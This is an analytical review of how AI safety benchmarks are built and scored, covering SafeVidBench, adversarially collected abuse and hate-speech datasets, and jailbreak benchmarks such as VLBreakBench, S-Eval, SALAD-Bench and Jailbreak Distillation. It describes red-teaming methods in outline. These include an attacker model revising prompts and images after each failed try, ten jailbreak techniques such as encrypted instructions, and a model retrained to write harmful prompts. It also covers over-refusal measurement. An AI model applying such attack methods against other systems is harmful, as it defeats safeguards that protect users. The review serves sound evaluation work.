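LLaVA-NeXT-Video improved on all of them, but unevenly. On HarmEval, a text benchmark of 550 plain harmful questions, its safety rate rose from 74.73% to 94.00%. On the hardest version of the image benchmark MM-SafetyBench, it rose from 42.02% to 74.31%. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful text requests, it rose from 0.96% to only 22.68%, even though the model responded safely to 96% of the base split. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the same data, rose from 77.32% to 99.68% on StrongREJECT.

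The StrongREJECT scores are strange in other ways. Gemini 1.5 Pro led the base split of SafeVidBench but scored 1.28% on StrongREJECT, while GPT-4o scored 100%. Either these models treat text very differently from video, or there was an error in running or scoring the test.

Sun and colleagues similarly found that their video safety training helped less on tests less like their own benchmark. They report an improvement of 71.1% on that benchmark, and of 59.1%, 44.3% and 15.0% on three outside image sets. Results on a benchmark the team built alongside its training data are probably near the upper end of what the training achieves elsewhere.

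#### Did the trained models become too cautious?

SafeVidBench has no harmless questions, so it can't measure over-refusal. Wang and colleagues address this by reporting a "helpful rate" on two of the outside benchmarks, and they describe this rate as measuring useful and harmless responses to benign queries. The trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a helpful rate of 100% on StrongREJECT, which they take as a sign that it wasn't overly cautious.

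The published numbers fit a different definition of the helpful rate, which seems to be the share of *safe* responses that the judge also found helpful. Before training, LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave 3 safe responses on StrongREJECT and had a helpful rate of 66.67%, or 2 out of 3. Claude gave 312 safe responses and had a helpful rate of 63.46%, or 198 out of 312. If this reading is right, the trained model's 100% means that all 71 of its safe responses offered something useful beyond a refusal. That is a good result for the style of its answers, but it is weak evidence about over-refusal because the requests were harmful.

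Better evidence on over-refusal comes from MMBench-Video, a test of ordinary questions about videos. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's average score rose from 0.975 to 1.11 on perception and fell from 1.14 to 0.99 on reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 1.31 to 1.27 on perception and from 1.31 to 1.24 on reasoning. A model that refused most requests would have lost far more. However, over-refusal is most common on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to store household chemicals safely. The researchers report no test built around such questions.

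### No published scores for newer models

All sixteen models came out before the May 2025 preprint, and there appear to be no published SafeVidBench scores for later models. Zhang and colleagues tested some newer open models in 2026 but used other benchmarks. Limited access may be one reason, since the benchmark has no entry of its own on Hugging Face. Current models may have saturated the base split, and it is unclear whether they still find the rewritten questions difficult.

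## Abusive-language datasets built in rounds against a classifier

Researchers were paying people to write harder safety tests years before SafeVidBench. The early tests were mostly for classifiers, programs that label a message as offensive or safe. A website or chatbot can use a classifier to block abuse, so people who want to post abuse look for wording that it misses. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) made this search a way of collecting data. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where one team builds a program, another looks for flaws in it, and the builders fix them.

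### Build it, break it, fix it

The starting classifier was a version of the language model BERT, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For the standard set, crowdworkers wrote messages they considered offensive. For the adversarial set, they had to write offensive messages that the classifier labeled safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries for each, and saw the classifier's label after every try. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and started again. From the second round on, a message succeeded only if both the original classifier and the newest one labeled it safe.

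Three rounds produced 3,000 adversarial messages, and the researchers collected 3,000 standard ones for comparison. They added 27,000 harmless messages from ordinary chat to each set and held back 3,000 of each set's 30,000 messages for testing.

The table gives F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags), so it is low if either is low. The training data for each retrained classifier consisted of the Wikipedia comments and all three rounds of its own kind of data.

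| Test set | Original classifier | Retrained on standard data | Retrained on adversarial data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Standard, all rounds | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier's recall on the adversarial set had to be zero, because every offensive message in the set had already passed it. The classifier retrained on standard data is more informative because nobody wrote messages to fool it. Its score still fell from 88.0 on the standard set to 41.8 on the adversarial one. However, it was trained on the same Wikipedia comments as the original, so it probably made some of the same errors.

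Adversarial training clearly helped on adversarial messages, but the test messages came from the same rounds as the training messages. The classifier that Dinan and colleagues retrained on round 1 alone gives better evidence of general learning. It had not trained on the round 3 messages, and they were not written to fool it, yet it scored 32.1 on them. The three classifiers trained on standard data scored between 12.3 and 17.1. These scores are rough because the test had only 100 offensive messages.

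Adversarial training also made the classifier flag more harmless messages, which is the classifier equivalent of over-refusal. On the first round of the standard test, the published precision and recall imply that the adversarially trained classifier flagged 34 of the 900 harmless messages, compared with 11 for the one trained on standard data.

#### How the wording changed

About 18% of the standard messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of adversarial messages in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of standard messages and 9.8% of adversarial messages from round 3. Annotators also compared 100 messages of each kind without knowing which was which. They found figurative language in 19% of the adversarial messages and 11% of the standard ones, and judged that 14% of the adversarial messages required world knowledge, compared with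 8% of the standard ones. The adversarial messages were about as long as the standard ones, so length can't explain the difference in difficulty.

However, the subject matter changed along with the wording. In the same samples, bullying fell from 60% of the standard messages to 28% of the adversarial ones, while attacks on protected groups rose from 16% to 25%. The workers wrote every message from scratch, so there are no matched pairs. Some of the drop between the two sets may therefore come from a different mix of harms.

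The classifier became harder for workers to beat, and their average score fell from 4.56 points out of five in round 1 to 1.6 in round 3. The researchers then asked them to continue a conversation with a reply that was offensive only in context. For example, one speaker says that she loves to read, and the other answers that reading the menu doesn't count. The average score rose to 2.89, so the three rounds of repairs had protected the classifier much better against single messages than against remarks that depend on context.

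#### From classifiers to chatbots

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes the next step, in which crowdworkers tried to goad the chatbot itself into unsafe replies and marked each reply safe or unsafe. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) used 180 of these conversations as the hardest in a series of test settings that began with safe conversation. Automatic tools generally flagged more of the chatbots' replies as the settings got harder. This design is close to a benchmark with a base and a challenge split.

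### Hate speech and its altered copies

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran a similar loop for hate speech, with 20 trained annotators instead of crowdworkers. They made two important changes. Annotators tried to fool the classifier with both hateful entries that looked harmless and harmless entries that looked hateful. The researchers also kept entries that failed to fool it, so their sets don't consist only of one model's errors.

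In round 1, annotators tried to fool a classifier using their own ideas. The classifier had been trained on about 469,000 entries from eleven older datasets. In round 2, annotators received a list of known weaknesses to exploit. In round 3, they adapted real hateful content from online, and in round 4, each annotator concentrated on hatred of one group. Before each later round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

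From round 2 on, half of each round consisted of altered copies of existing entries. Annotators changed each entry as little as possible to flip its label from hateful to harmless or the other way round. For instance, replacing an ethnic group with "the local council" can turn hatred into an ordinary complaint. This is the opposite of rewriting an entry while preserving its intent. Altered copies reveal when a classifier flags every mention of a group, which a set containing only harmful entries can't do.

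The table shows how often the entries fooled the classifier of the day.

| Round | Entries | All entries (%) | Hateful entries (%) | Harmless entries (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7 | 49.2 | 64.6 |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3 | 29.7 | 38.9 |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8 | 35.1 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 23.7 |

(In their text, Vidgen and colleagues swap the hateful and harmless figures for rounds 1 and 4. The order here is the one that fits the totals.)

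Most of the improvement was on harmless entries, where the error rate fell by 41 points. On hateful entries, the rate fell by 19.5 points after the first round and then rose slightly. Over the three rounds with detailed labels, the classifier misclassified 18.2% of threats but 46.4% of implicit or subtle abuse.

These error rates are a poor measure of the classifiers' progress because the task kept changing. The annotators became more skilled, which would raise the rates. But the rates from round 2 on appear to include the altered copies, which could lower them because annotators wrote those copies without seeing the classifier's predictions.

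HateCheck, an outside test of 3,728 entries covering 29 specific kinds of hateful and harmless statement, gives a steadier comparison of the classifiers. The first classified 60% of the entries correctly and the fourth 95%. The second, trained on a first round that was 65% hateful and had no altered copies, was right on 91% of the hateful entries but only 67% of the harmless ones. The fourth, trained on two rounds with altered copies, was right on 95% and 93%. The altered copies may well have corrected the tendency to flag harmless entries, though the later classifiers also had more data. Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck isn't fully independent, because the weaknesses they listed for round 2 resemble the ones it tests.

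The classifier also did much worse on entries by annotators whose writing it hadn't trained on, apparently because it had learned some annotators' writing habits as well as the features of hate speech. Half of each test set therefore came from annotators who were absent from the training data. A challenge split written by a handful of people could have the same weakness.

### Why such a set is unfair to its target

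Suppose two classifiers each label 900 of 1,000 messages correctly, and their errors are unrelated. A researcher keeps only the 100 messages that the first classifier gets wrong. On those messages, the first classifier scores 0% and the second scores about 90%, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to model-in-the-loop collection, arguing that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A developer can top the ranking with a model that makes as many errors as the target model used during collection, as long as the errors are different, because the examples that would expose them never entered the set. The method also excludes examples that test skills the target already has. If the target recognizes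 every open threat, the set will contain no open threats, and a new model's score will not fall if it misses them.

Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but data from the two abuse projects support it. On round 3, Dinan and colleagues' newest classifier scored zero by construction, below its predecessor's 32.1. On round 1, it beat its predecessor 79.0 to 71.8. Anyone who ranked the two on round 3 alone would conclude that retraining had made the classifier worse.

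Vidgen and colleagues' sets show a milder form of the problem. Their first classifier trailed one trained only on round 2 entries by 11 points on the round 3 test set and by 14 on round 4, but by 36 on round 1, which annotators had written against the first classifier. The first classifier scored 44.8 on round 1 and between 54 and 66 on the three later rounds, even though Vidgen and colleagues describe the later rounds as harder. Much of round 1's difficulty therefore seems to have been specific to the first classifier, though the comparison isn't exact because round 1 has no altered copies and a different balance of hateful and harmless entries.

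#### A larger experiment

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection with 18 language models on four existing tests of language understanding. They filtered each test with one model at a time. To do this, they trained many weak classifiers on the model's internal representations of the examples, removed the examples these classifiers predicted easily, and repeated this on the rest. They then ran all 18 models on the remaining examples.

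The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about a third. But the models' ranking depended on which model was used for filtering. When the filtering model and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose. The researchers had trained the two copies separately, so the disadvantage extended to models closely related to the filtering model as well as to the filtering model itself.

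The rankings are unstable partly because the scores are close together. If every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. Disputed examples may also contribute, because stronger filters kept more of the examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the right label. The same thing may have happened in the hate-speech rounds, where agreement between annotators fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) as subtle abuse became more common. In a safety benchmark, some failures on a harder set could also be cases where reasonable people disagree about whether a response is harmful.

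There is less evidence about sets that people write against a model. Phang and colleagues examined ANLI, which crowdworkers wrote in three rounds. On rounds 2 and 3, most models did about as well as guessing, while the target, RoBERTa-Large, did much worse than guessing. The strongest models still scored highest. The 18 models in the study included only two of the target models used to build such sets, and Phang and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions from those two.

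### Several targets and repeated rounds

The main defence comes from Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in their paper on *Dynabench*, an online platform for collecting data against live models. The hate-speech project was one of its first four tasks. Kiela and colleagues accept that a dataset can depend too heavily on the one model it targets, and they propose targeting several models with different architectures at once. They would also test new models on every past round and on good fixed test sets, not just on the latest round. If a new model has a weakness that earlier targets lacked, annotators can find it in the next round. Kiela and colleagues admit that no collection can account for models that don't exist yet.

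Using several target classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. From round 2 on, Dinan and colleagues' workers had to fool two classifiers, but fewer than 1% of the messages they tried in rounds 2 and 3 fooled the newer one but not the original, so the second target made little difference. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining diverse models, but they expect this to require far more resources and not solve the problem of disputed examples.

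*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence for repeated rounds. Crowdworkers wrote statements about ten short passages for 20 rounds under three conditions: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model retrained after every round. Each condition produced 11,000 statements before checking. Statements written against the retrained model were the most varied. Those written against the fixed model were slightly more similar to one another than those written with no model, seemingly because attacking an unchanging target encourages people to repeat what works.

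Wallace and colleagues then trained models on the three collections and tested them on examples that experts had written without targeting a model. Training on the changing-model data gave 26% fewer errors than training on the no-model data. The changing-model data also helped ALBERT, a newer model that had not been a target. ALBERT's accuracy was 83.1% with the no-model data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the changing-model data.

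This weakens the worry that adversarial examples reflect only the weaknesses of the model they target. But the study concerns training data, and examples that are useful for training a new model can still rank the old target too low when used as a benchmark. The benefits also appeared late, since data collected without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds. Dinan and colleagues stopped after three single-message rounds, and Vidgen and colleagues stopped after four.

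### ContentBench and a target that aged

Selection against a single model is still in use. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, which measures how well cheap language models can sort texts for social scientists. It has a core split and a hard split of 500 posts each, though it isn't a safety benchmark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, which are short comments on academic research. A post entered the benchmark only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on its label, and Haman then checked every label himself.

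The core split has 100 posts in each of five categories, such as genuine praise and sarcastic criticism. The hard split contains only sarcastic criticism that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had misclassified. Jailbreak Distillation, a method for building safety benchmarks, also selects its prompts automatically.

When Haman tested 59 models in September 2025, the ten best recognized between 96.2% and 100% of the hard split's 500 posts as sarcastic, and five of them recognized all 500. The split had been built to defeat a model from an earlier generation, and the leading cheap models saturated it from the start. It could still distinguish weaker models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer and got 76% of the core split right but only 4% of the hard split.

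That 72-point gap could come almost entirely from the mix of categories rather than from selecting posts against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sarcasm makes up a fifth of the core split, so a model that never recognized it could still score 80% there, but it would score 0% on the hard split, which contains only sarcastic posts. The fair comparison is between the hard split and the 100 sarcastic posts in the core split. Those were difficult even without selection, since the average model recognized only 52% of them, compared with at least 93% in every other category.

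### Rewriting without a target

People can also make prompts harder without testing them on a model, as SafeVidBench's annotators apparently did when they rewrote its base questions following written instructions. With this method, no model scores zero just because the prompts were selected for defeating it. The method also keeps disguised prompts that current models already handle correctly, so a later model that fails on them will lose points.

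Without a model, writers have to guess what will be difficult. Wallace and colleagues found that people who wrote this way left more clues to the correct label in their statements. A program given the statements without the passages they referred to predicted the right label 75.4% of the time for the no-model data and about 70% for the other two collections. Feedback from a model can encourage lazy habits too. Some of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators reused one sentence template with different groups filled in, partly because it kept fooling the classifier, until the researchers banned the practice.

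Rewriting existing text and trying to fool a target model are separate choices, and a benchmark can combine them. In one Dynabench project, workers tried to fool a model that classifies text as positive or negative. Some edited a sentence from a real product or service review, and others wrote from scratch. The edited sentences had more varied language, which suggests that starting from existing text doesn't necessarily narrow the wording.

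Dinan and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of having a classifier to write against, since their two groups of messages came from nearly identical instructions. But the workers who wrote the standard messages had no reason to disguise them, whereas SafeVidBench's annotators were told to be subtle. The large difference between the standard and adversarial messages therefore combines the effect of trying to disguise a message with the effect of seeing whether the disguise worked.

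## VLBreakBench and S-Eval: harder sets made without human writers

People wrote the harder prompts in SafeVidBench and in the abuse datasets. A model can also do this work, including revising a prompt after a failed attempt. VLBreakBench is the closest machine-made counterpart to SafeVidBench. It has a base set and a challenge set, and tests models that take an image together with text. *IDEATOR* (2024) introduced it as VLJailbreakBench. The two benchmarks come from overlapping groups in Shanghai, and Xingjun Ma of Fudan University is a corresponding author on both papers.

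### How a model writes the attacks

The method uses an attacker model, an image generator and a target model. The attacker receives a harmful goal and writes a text prompt and a description of a picture. The image generator draws the picture, and the target responds to the picture and text together. The attacker then reads the response, notes why the attempt worked or failed, and writes a new prompt and description. The target does not see earlier attempts. The researchers choose how many rounds each sequence lasts and how many separate sequences to run for each goal.

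More attempts reveal more failures. In a trial with 100 goals against MiniGPT-4, an early open model, plain requests obtained a harmful response for 35% of the goals. A single attack attempt succeeded for 45%, and seven sequences of three rounds succeeded for 94%. If each attempt had an independent 45% chance, seven attempts would succeed on 98.5% of the goals. Seven single-round sequences succeeded on 85%, so the attempts were not independent, and some goals must be much harder to attack than others. Attacks with text alone succeeded on 86% of the goals, so the picture added only a little.

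For VLBreakBench, Gemini wrote 20 harmful requests for each of 46 narrow kinds of harm. GPT-4o and Llama 3 removed four that looked harmless, which left 916. The researchers then ran the attack on these requests with two different pairs of models:

| | Base set | Challenge set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | MiniGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, then Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| Target | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o mini |
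| Most attempts per request | 10 | 9 |
| Successful attacks kept per request | 1 | 3 |
| Size | 916 | 2,738 |

The number of attempts is nearly the same for both sets, so they differ mainly in how capable the attacker is and how cautious the target is. Gemini ran with its safety settings switched off.

The researchers used model-in-the-loop collection for both sets, keeping only attacks that had worked on the target. Every item in the base set is therefore already a jailbreak, unlike the plain requests in SafeVidBench's base set, and the gap between the two sets reflects the difference between a weak attack and a strong one. The 916 plain requests would make a natural third set, but the researchers published no scores on them.

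The two sets start from the same requests, but a challenge item has a new picture as well as new text. The sizes of the sets also don't quite match. The category for manipulation of economic data, for example, has 18 base items and 60 challenge items, although three per request would make 54. Perhaps the researchers re-sorted some items after the attack.

### Scores on VLBreakBench

Wang and colleagues used VLBreakBench as one of their tests outside SafeVidBench. The table gives the attack success rates they reported for nine of their models before any safety training. The gap here is the rise in attack success.

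| Model | Base (%) | Challenge (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.09 | 19.65 | 18.56 |
| GPT-4o | 8.52 | 46.31 | 37.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.84 | 72.21 | 57.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20.63 | 71.44 | 50.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.24 | 63.84 | 39.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.53 | 64.94 | 38.41 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 28.82 | 57.60 | 28.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.38 | 66.84 | 13.46 |
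| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 68.00 | 63.84 | −4.16 |

The figures for the six commercial models match those in *IDEATOR* to two decimal places, except for GPT-4o mini's base rate, which *IDEATOR* lists as 14.85%. Wang and colleagues almost certainly copied them. If so, the table mixes scores from two judges, because *IDEATOR* used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o.

LLaVA-OneVision appears in both papers with different scores, which gives some idea of how much this could matter. Its base rate is 29.07% in the original, almost the same as in the table, but its challenge rate is 68.70%, eleven points higher. The gap between its base and challenge rates is therefore about 40 points in the original and 29 in the table. The two teams may have run slightly different versions of the model, but a difference between judges seems a likely cause. Many challenge prompts ask for fiction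 or a research scenario, and judges can easily disagree about whether a harmful passage inside one counts as a harmful response.

#### The model the attacker practised on

GPT-4o mini, the model the attacker targeted when writing the challenge set, has the largest gap between the base and challenge sets. In the original results for eleven models, it tied for fourth safest on the base set and came last on the challenge set. The researchers say they expected this. Earlier targets in the abuse datasets were penalized in the same way. GPT-4o, from the same developer, stayed near the top, so the penalty doesn't seem to extend to it.

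More surprisingly, GPT-4o mini's rate is only 72%. Every challenge item had supposedly succeeded against it once, so the rate should have been near 100%. Chance probably explains part of the shortfall. A prompt that gets a harmful response half the time has a good chance of passing a filter that requires one success, but it will still fail half the time when rerun. A stricter judge or an update to the model could also have lowered the rate.

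LLaVA-NeXT-Video is the only model in the table that did worse on the base set than on the challenge set. A simple explanation is that it refuses so little that a cleverer attack had almost nothing to add. The attacker wrote the base set against LLaVA-1.5, an earlier model in the same family, but that explains the result less well because LLaVA-OneVision is also in the family and did far better. Wang and colleagues report exactly the same challenge rate for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the small negative gap deserves some caution.

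### GPT-4o on the two benchmarks

GPT-4o had no gap on SafeVidBench but has one of 38 points on VLBreakBench. One could conclude that machine-made attacks work on GPT-4o and human rewriting doesn't, but the scores on each set suggest something else:

| GPT-4o's safety rate | Base (%) | Challenge (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeVidBench | 55.34 | 55.74 |
| VLBreakBench | 91.48 | 53.69 |

GPT-4o was about equally safe on the two challenge sets, so its gaps between base and challenge sets differ because of the base sets. It failed on 45% of SafeVidBench's everyday questions but on less than 9% of VLBreakBench's base set, which contains jailbreaks that had worked on LLaVA-1.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows a milder form of the same pattern, with safety rates of 87.75% on SafeVidBench's base split and 98.91% on VLBreakBench's base set. Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini was also 17 points less safe on VLBreakBench's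 challenge set than on SafeVidBench's, perhaps because that set's jailbreaks targeted it.

Several things could make SafeVidBench's base split harder for GPT-4o. It uses video instead of still images, and a model may refuse less readily when a question comes with video. Its questions also don't look like attacks, and a model trained to detect jailbreaks may refuse MiniGPT-4's clumsy ones but still answer an ordinary-sounding question about a clip. The two benchmarks use different lists of harms and different judges as well.

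The challenge sets are also hard to compare. SafeVidBench's annotators reworded each question once, apparently without a model to test it on. VLBreakBench's attacker had up to nine attempts, read the target's responses, and could also change the picture. That procedure may be a stronger attack whether a human or a model carries it out. To separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the procedure, researchers could give human annotators the same 916 requests, target and nine attempts, and have one judge label all the results.

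### What safety training changed

Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video on SafeVid-350K, a video dataset that contains no VLBreakBench attacks. The training still cut the model's attack success rate on VLBreakBench's base set from 68.00% to 16.48%, a relative reduction of 76%. On the challenge set, the rate fell from 63.84% to 43.57%, a relative reduction of only 32%. On SafeVidBench, which uses human-rewritten challenge questions, the same training removed 92% of the model's failures on the base split and 74% on the challenge split. The safety gains therefore carried over fairly well to weak jailbreaks but much less to strong ones, and a developer who relied only on the human-rewritten questions would have overestimated the gain on VLBreakBench's challenge set.

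Training removed 84% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failures on the base set and 55% on the challenge set, so the stronger attacks were again harder to fix. The order seems to reverse in percentage points, with a fall of 20.31 on the base set and 35.17 on the challenge set, but the base failure rate started at only 24.24% and had little room to fall.

### S-Eval: ten attacks on every prompt

*S-EVAL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger text benchmark. It has 20,000 base prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, covering 102 kinds of risk. Applying ten known jailbreak techniques to each base prompt gives another 200,000 attack prompts.

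Yuan and colleagues retrained Qwen-14B-Chat to write both sets because ordinary chat models often refuse to write harmful prompts. They compared it with GPT-4 on prompts about crime. GPT-4 refused 80% of the requests and produced a usable prompt for 12.3%, while the retrained model refused none and produced a usable prompt for 82.8%. The retrained model's prompts were also harder, with five test models responding safely to 63.1% of them on average, compared with 75.1% of GPT-4's. The difficulty of a base split thus depends partly on which model writes it, even when the risks and instructions are the same.

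People supplied the examples for S-Eval's prompt generation, which Yuan and colleagues describe as fully automated. Professional content reviewers wrote or collected prompts for the model to learn from, and the team rewrote some by hand to make the intent less obvious. The model learned to do this too, and S-Eval uses it to produce some of its *base* prompts, which a benchmark built like SafeVidBench would have put in its challenge split.

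Two filters also removed prompts from the base set. The first removed near-duplicates, using a score of 0.2 × similarity of meaning + 0.8 × similarity of spelling, with a cutoff of 0.55. Two prompts that mean nearly the same thing (0.95) but share little wording (0.3) score 0.43, so both stay. This filter therefore keeps paraphrases that a filter based mainly on meaning would delete. The second ran each prompt on several models and dropped it if their responses were almost certainly safe.

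#### Three ways to read the same responses

Yuan and colleagues tested models on a sample of 2,000 base prompts and the 20,000 matching attack prompts. The table gives the share of harmful responses for some of the 17 models they tested in English. In the last column, a base prompt counts as a failure if any of its ten attacks succeeded.

| Model | Base (%) | Average over ten attacks (%) | Any of ten attacks (%) |
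| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ErnieBot 4.0 | 12.40 | 46.42 | 99.90 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 14.90 | 34.39 | 97.00 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 30.90 | 16.90 | 76.10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40.00 | 32.80 | 91.10 |
| GPT-4o | 48.00 | 33.21 | 95.90 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 58.10 | 58.84 | 99.50 |
| Average of all 17 | 38.37 | 43.61 | 95.59 |

The average gap is only about five points, and seven of the 17 models failed less often under attack than without it. GPT-4o's gap is −15 points. If an attack counts as successful when any of ten attempts succeeds, the gap becomes +48 points from the same responses. Both figures are correct, but the second is based on ten chances for the attacker and only one for the plain prompt.

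GPT-4o's average also combines attacks with very different success rates. One technique, which mixes several instructions with different purposes, succeeded 86.7% of the time, while another succeeded 2.1% of the time. If a developer has already trained against most of the techniques in an attack set, the set will look easy on average, even if one technique still works almost every time.

Some attacks also fail because the target model can't follow them. A model has to decode an encrypted instruction before it can comply, and Yuan and colleagues found that this attack tended to work better on more capable models. Encrypting the instruction succeeded about 1% of the time or less on most of the smaller open models, but 15.2% of the time on GPT-4o and 22.0% on ErnieBot. A high safety rate on encrypted prompts is therefore weak evidence that a smaller model is cautious.

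#### A check on the judge

Yuan and colleagues trained their own judge and tested it against human labels on 1,000 English responses. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses, was 88.2%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 72.4% and apparently missed about half of the unsafe responses. All the responses came from one model, and the new judge had trained on similar material, so the comparison favours it. Still, GPT-4-Turbo's result adds to the doubt about using GPT-4o as the judge on SafeVidBench.

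For attack prompts, the judge saw the original base prompt next to the response instead of the attack prompt, so it didn't have to infer the attacker's goal from the disguised prompt. This is an easy precaution for any benchmark with matched pairs.

### SALAD-Bench: selection before and after the attack

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *SALAD-Bench*, took about 21,000 base questions from older benchmarks and from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had retrained on roughly 500 harmful exchanges. The benchmark has 66 categories with at least 200 questions each. They wanted harder questions because, they note, modern models already handled traditional harmful questions safely about 99% of the time. Desai and colleagues still set SALAD-Bench aside, along with other benchmarks, because it looked saturated.

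Its attack-enhanced subset has 5,000 questions. Li and colleagues first put every base question to a group of models and discarded most of those that the models usually refused, which left about 4,000. They then used human-designed jailbreaks, attacker models and a mathematical search for effective strings of text to turn these into about 240,000 candidates. They tested the candidates on the same models and kept the 5,000 (about 2%) that drew unsafe responses from the largest share of them.

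Claude 2 was the safest commercial model on both sets, while Gemini's safety rate dropped to about 20% on the attack-enhanced subset. That drop combines several effects, because the subset starts with questions that models were already inclined to answer, adds attacks, and keeps only the attacks that worked best. S-Eval doesn't choose its attack prompts by success, which may be why its average gap is much smaller. A fair baseline for Gemini would be its score on the plain versions of the questions behind the subset's 5,000 attacks.

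### Choosing attacks that carry over, and replacing them

Published attacks tend to become less effective on newer models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports attack success rates for direct requests and for jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 4.33% on direct requests to 33.07% with jailbreaks. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the rates were 3.33% and 1.73%, and for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 2.33% and 3.53%. The newer models may be more robust in general, or their developers may have trained them against these particular techniques. Either way, a set of attacks that distinguished between models a year or two earlier can stop doing so.

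Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, designed a procedure that anyone can rerun when this happens. They used existing attack programs to turn 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench into a large pool of candidate prompts. They then tested each candidate on four small open models, called development models, and scored it by the number of models it jailbreaks. The 500 highest-scoring candidates become the benchmark. To renew the benchmark, researchers can add new attacks or development models and run the procedure again.

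The most informative test uses models that played no part in the selection. Zhang and colleagues measure effectiveness as the average attack success rate over a group of these models, and separability as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

| Set of prompts | Effectiveness (%) | Separability (%) | Original requests covered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4 | 75.6 | 100 |
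| Candidates chosen at random | 53.1 | 86.7 | 95 |
| Best candidates for each request | 73.3 | 84.4 | 100 |
| Best candidates overall | 81.8 | 71.1 | 77.5 |

These results come closest to separating the effect of attacking prompts from the effect of selecting them. The attacks alone raised the success rate by about 35 points. Choosing the best wordings for each request added another 20. Keeping only the highest-scoring candidates added the last 8.5 points, but it also dropped more than a fifth of the original requests. Nearly half of the total rise therefore came from selection.

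The hardest set was the worst at distinguishing models, slightly worse even than the plain requests. When most prompts succeed against most models, scores cluster near the top, just as they do near the bottom on a saturated benchmark. The set that covers every request is better for comparing models.

Zhang and colleagues also write that every held-out model had an attack success rate above 60%, but one of their tables lists a Llama 3 variant, LLaMA3-8B-RR, at 7.0%. If this model is among the ten included in the 81.8% average, the other nine averaged about 90%.

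#### Whether the development models matter

Selecting prompts with four models could still put related models at a disadvantage. To check, Zhang and colleagues removed the Llama models from the development group and rebuilt the benchmark. The attack success rate of a held-out Llama model with 70 billion parameters fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. Removing the Gemma model lowered a larger Gemma model's rate from 90.2% to 88.6%. These results are reassuring compared with GPT-4o mini's fall to last place on VLBreakBench, although a penalty is hard to detect when rates are already above 90%.

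A renewed benchmark should also rank models much as the old one did, or scores from different years will be hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues built a second version that shared no prompts with the first. Over ten models, the rank correlation between the two versions (Kendall's τ) was 0.822, which means that four of the 45 pairs of models were ordered differently. Both versions used the same attacks and development models, so the rankings might differ more if a renewal used new ones.

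A later study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), reports that attacks carried over much less often. Attacks found automatically against one generation of Google's Gemma models drew harmful responses from another generation only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. By comparison, the prompts in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, whose development group included a Gemma 2 model, succeeded 97.4% of the time on a Gemma 3 model.

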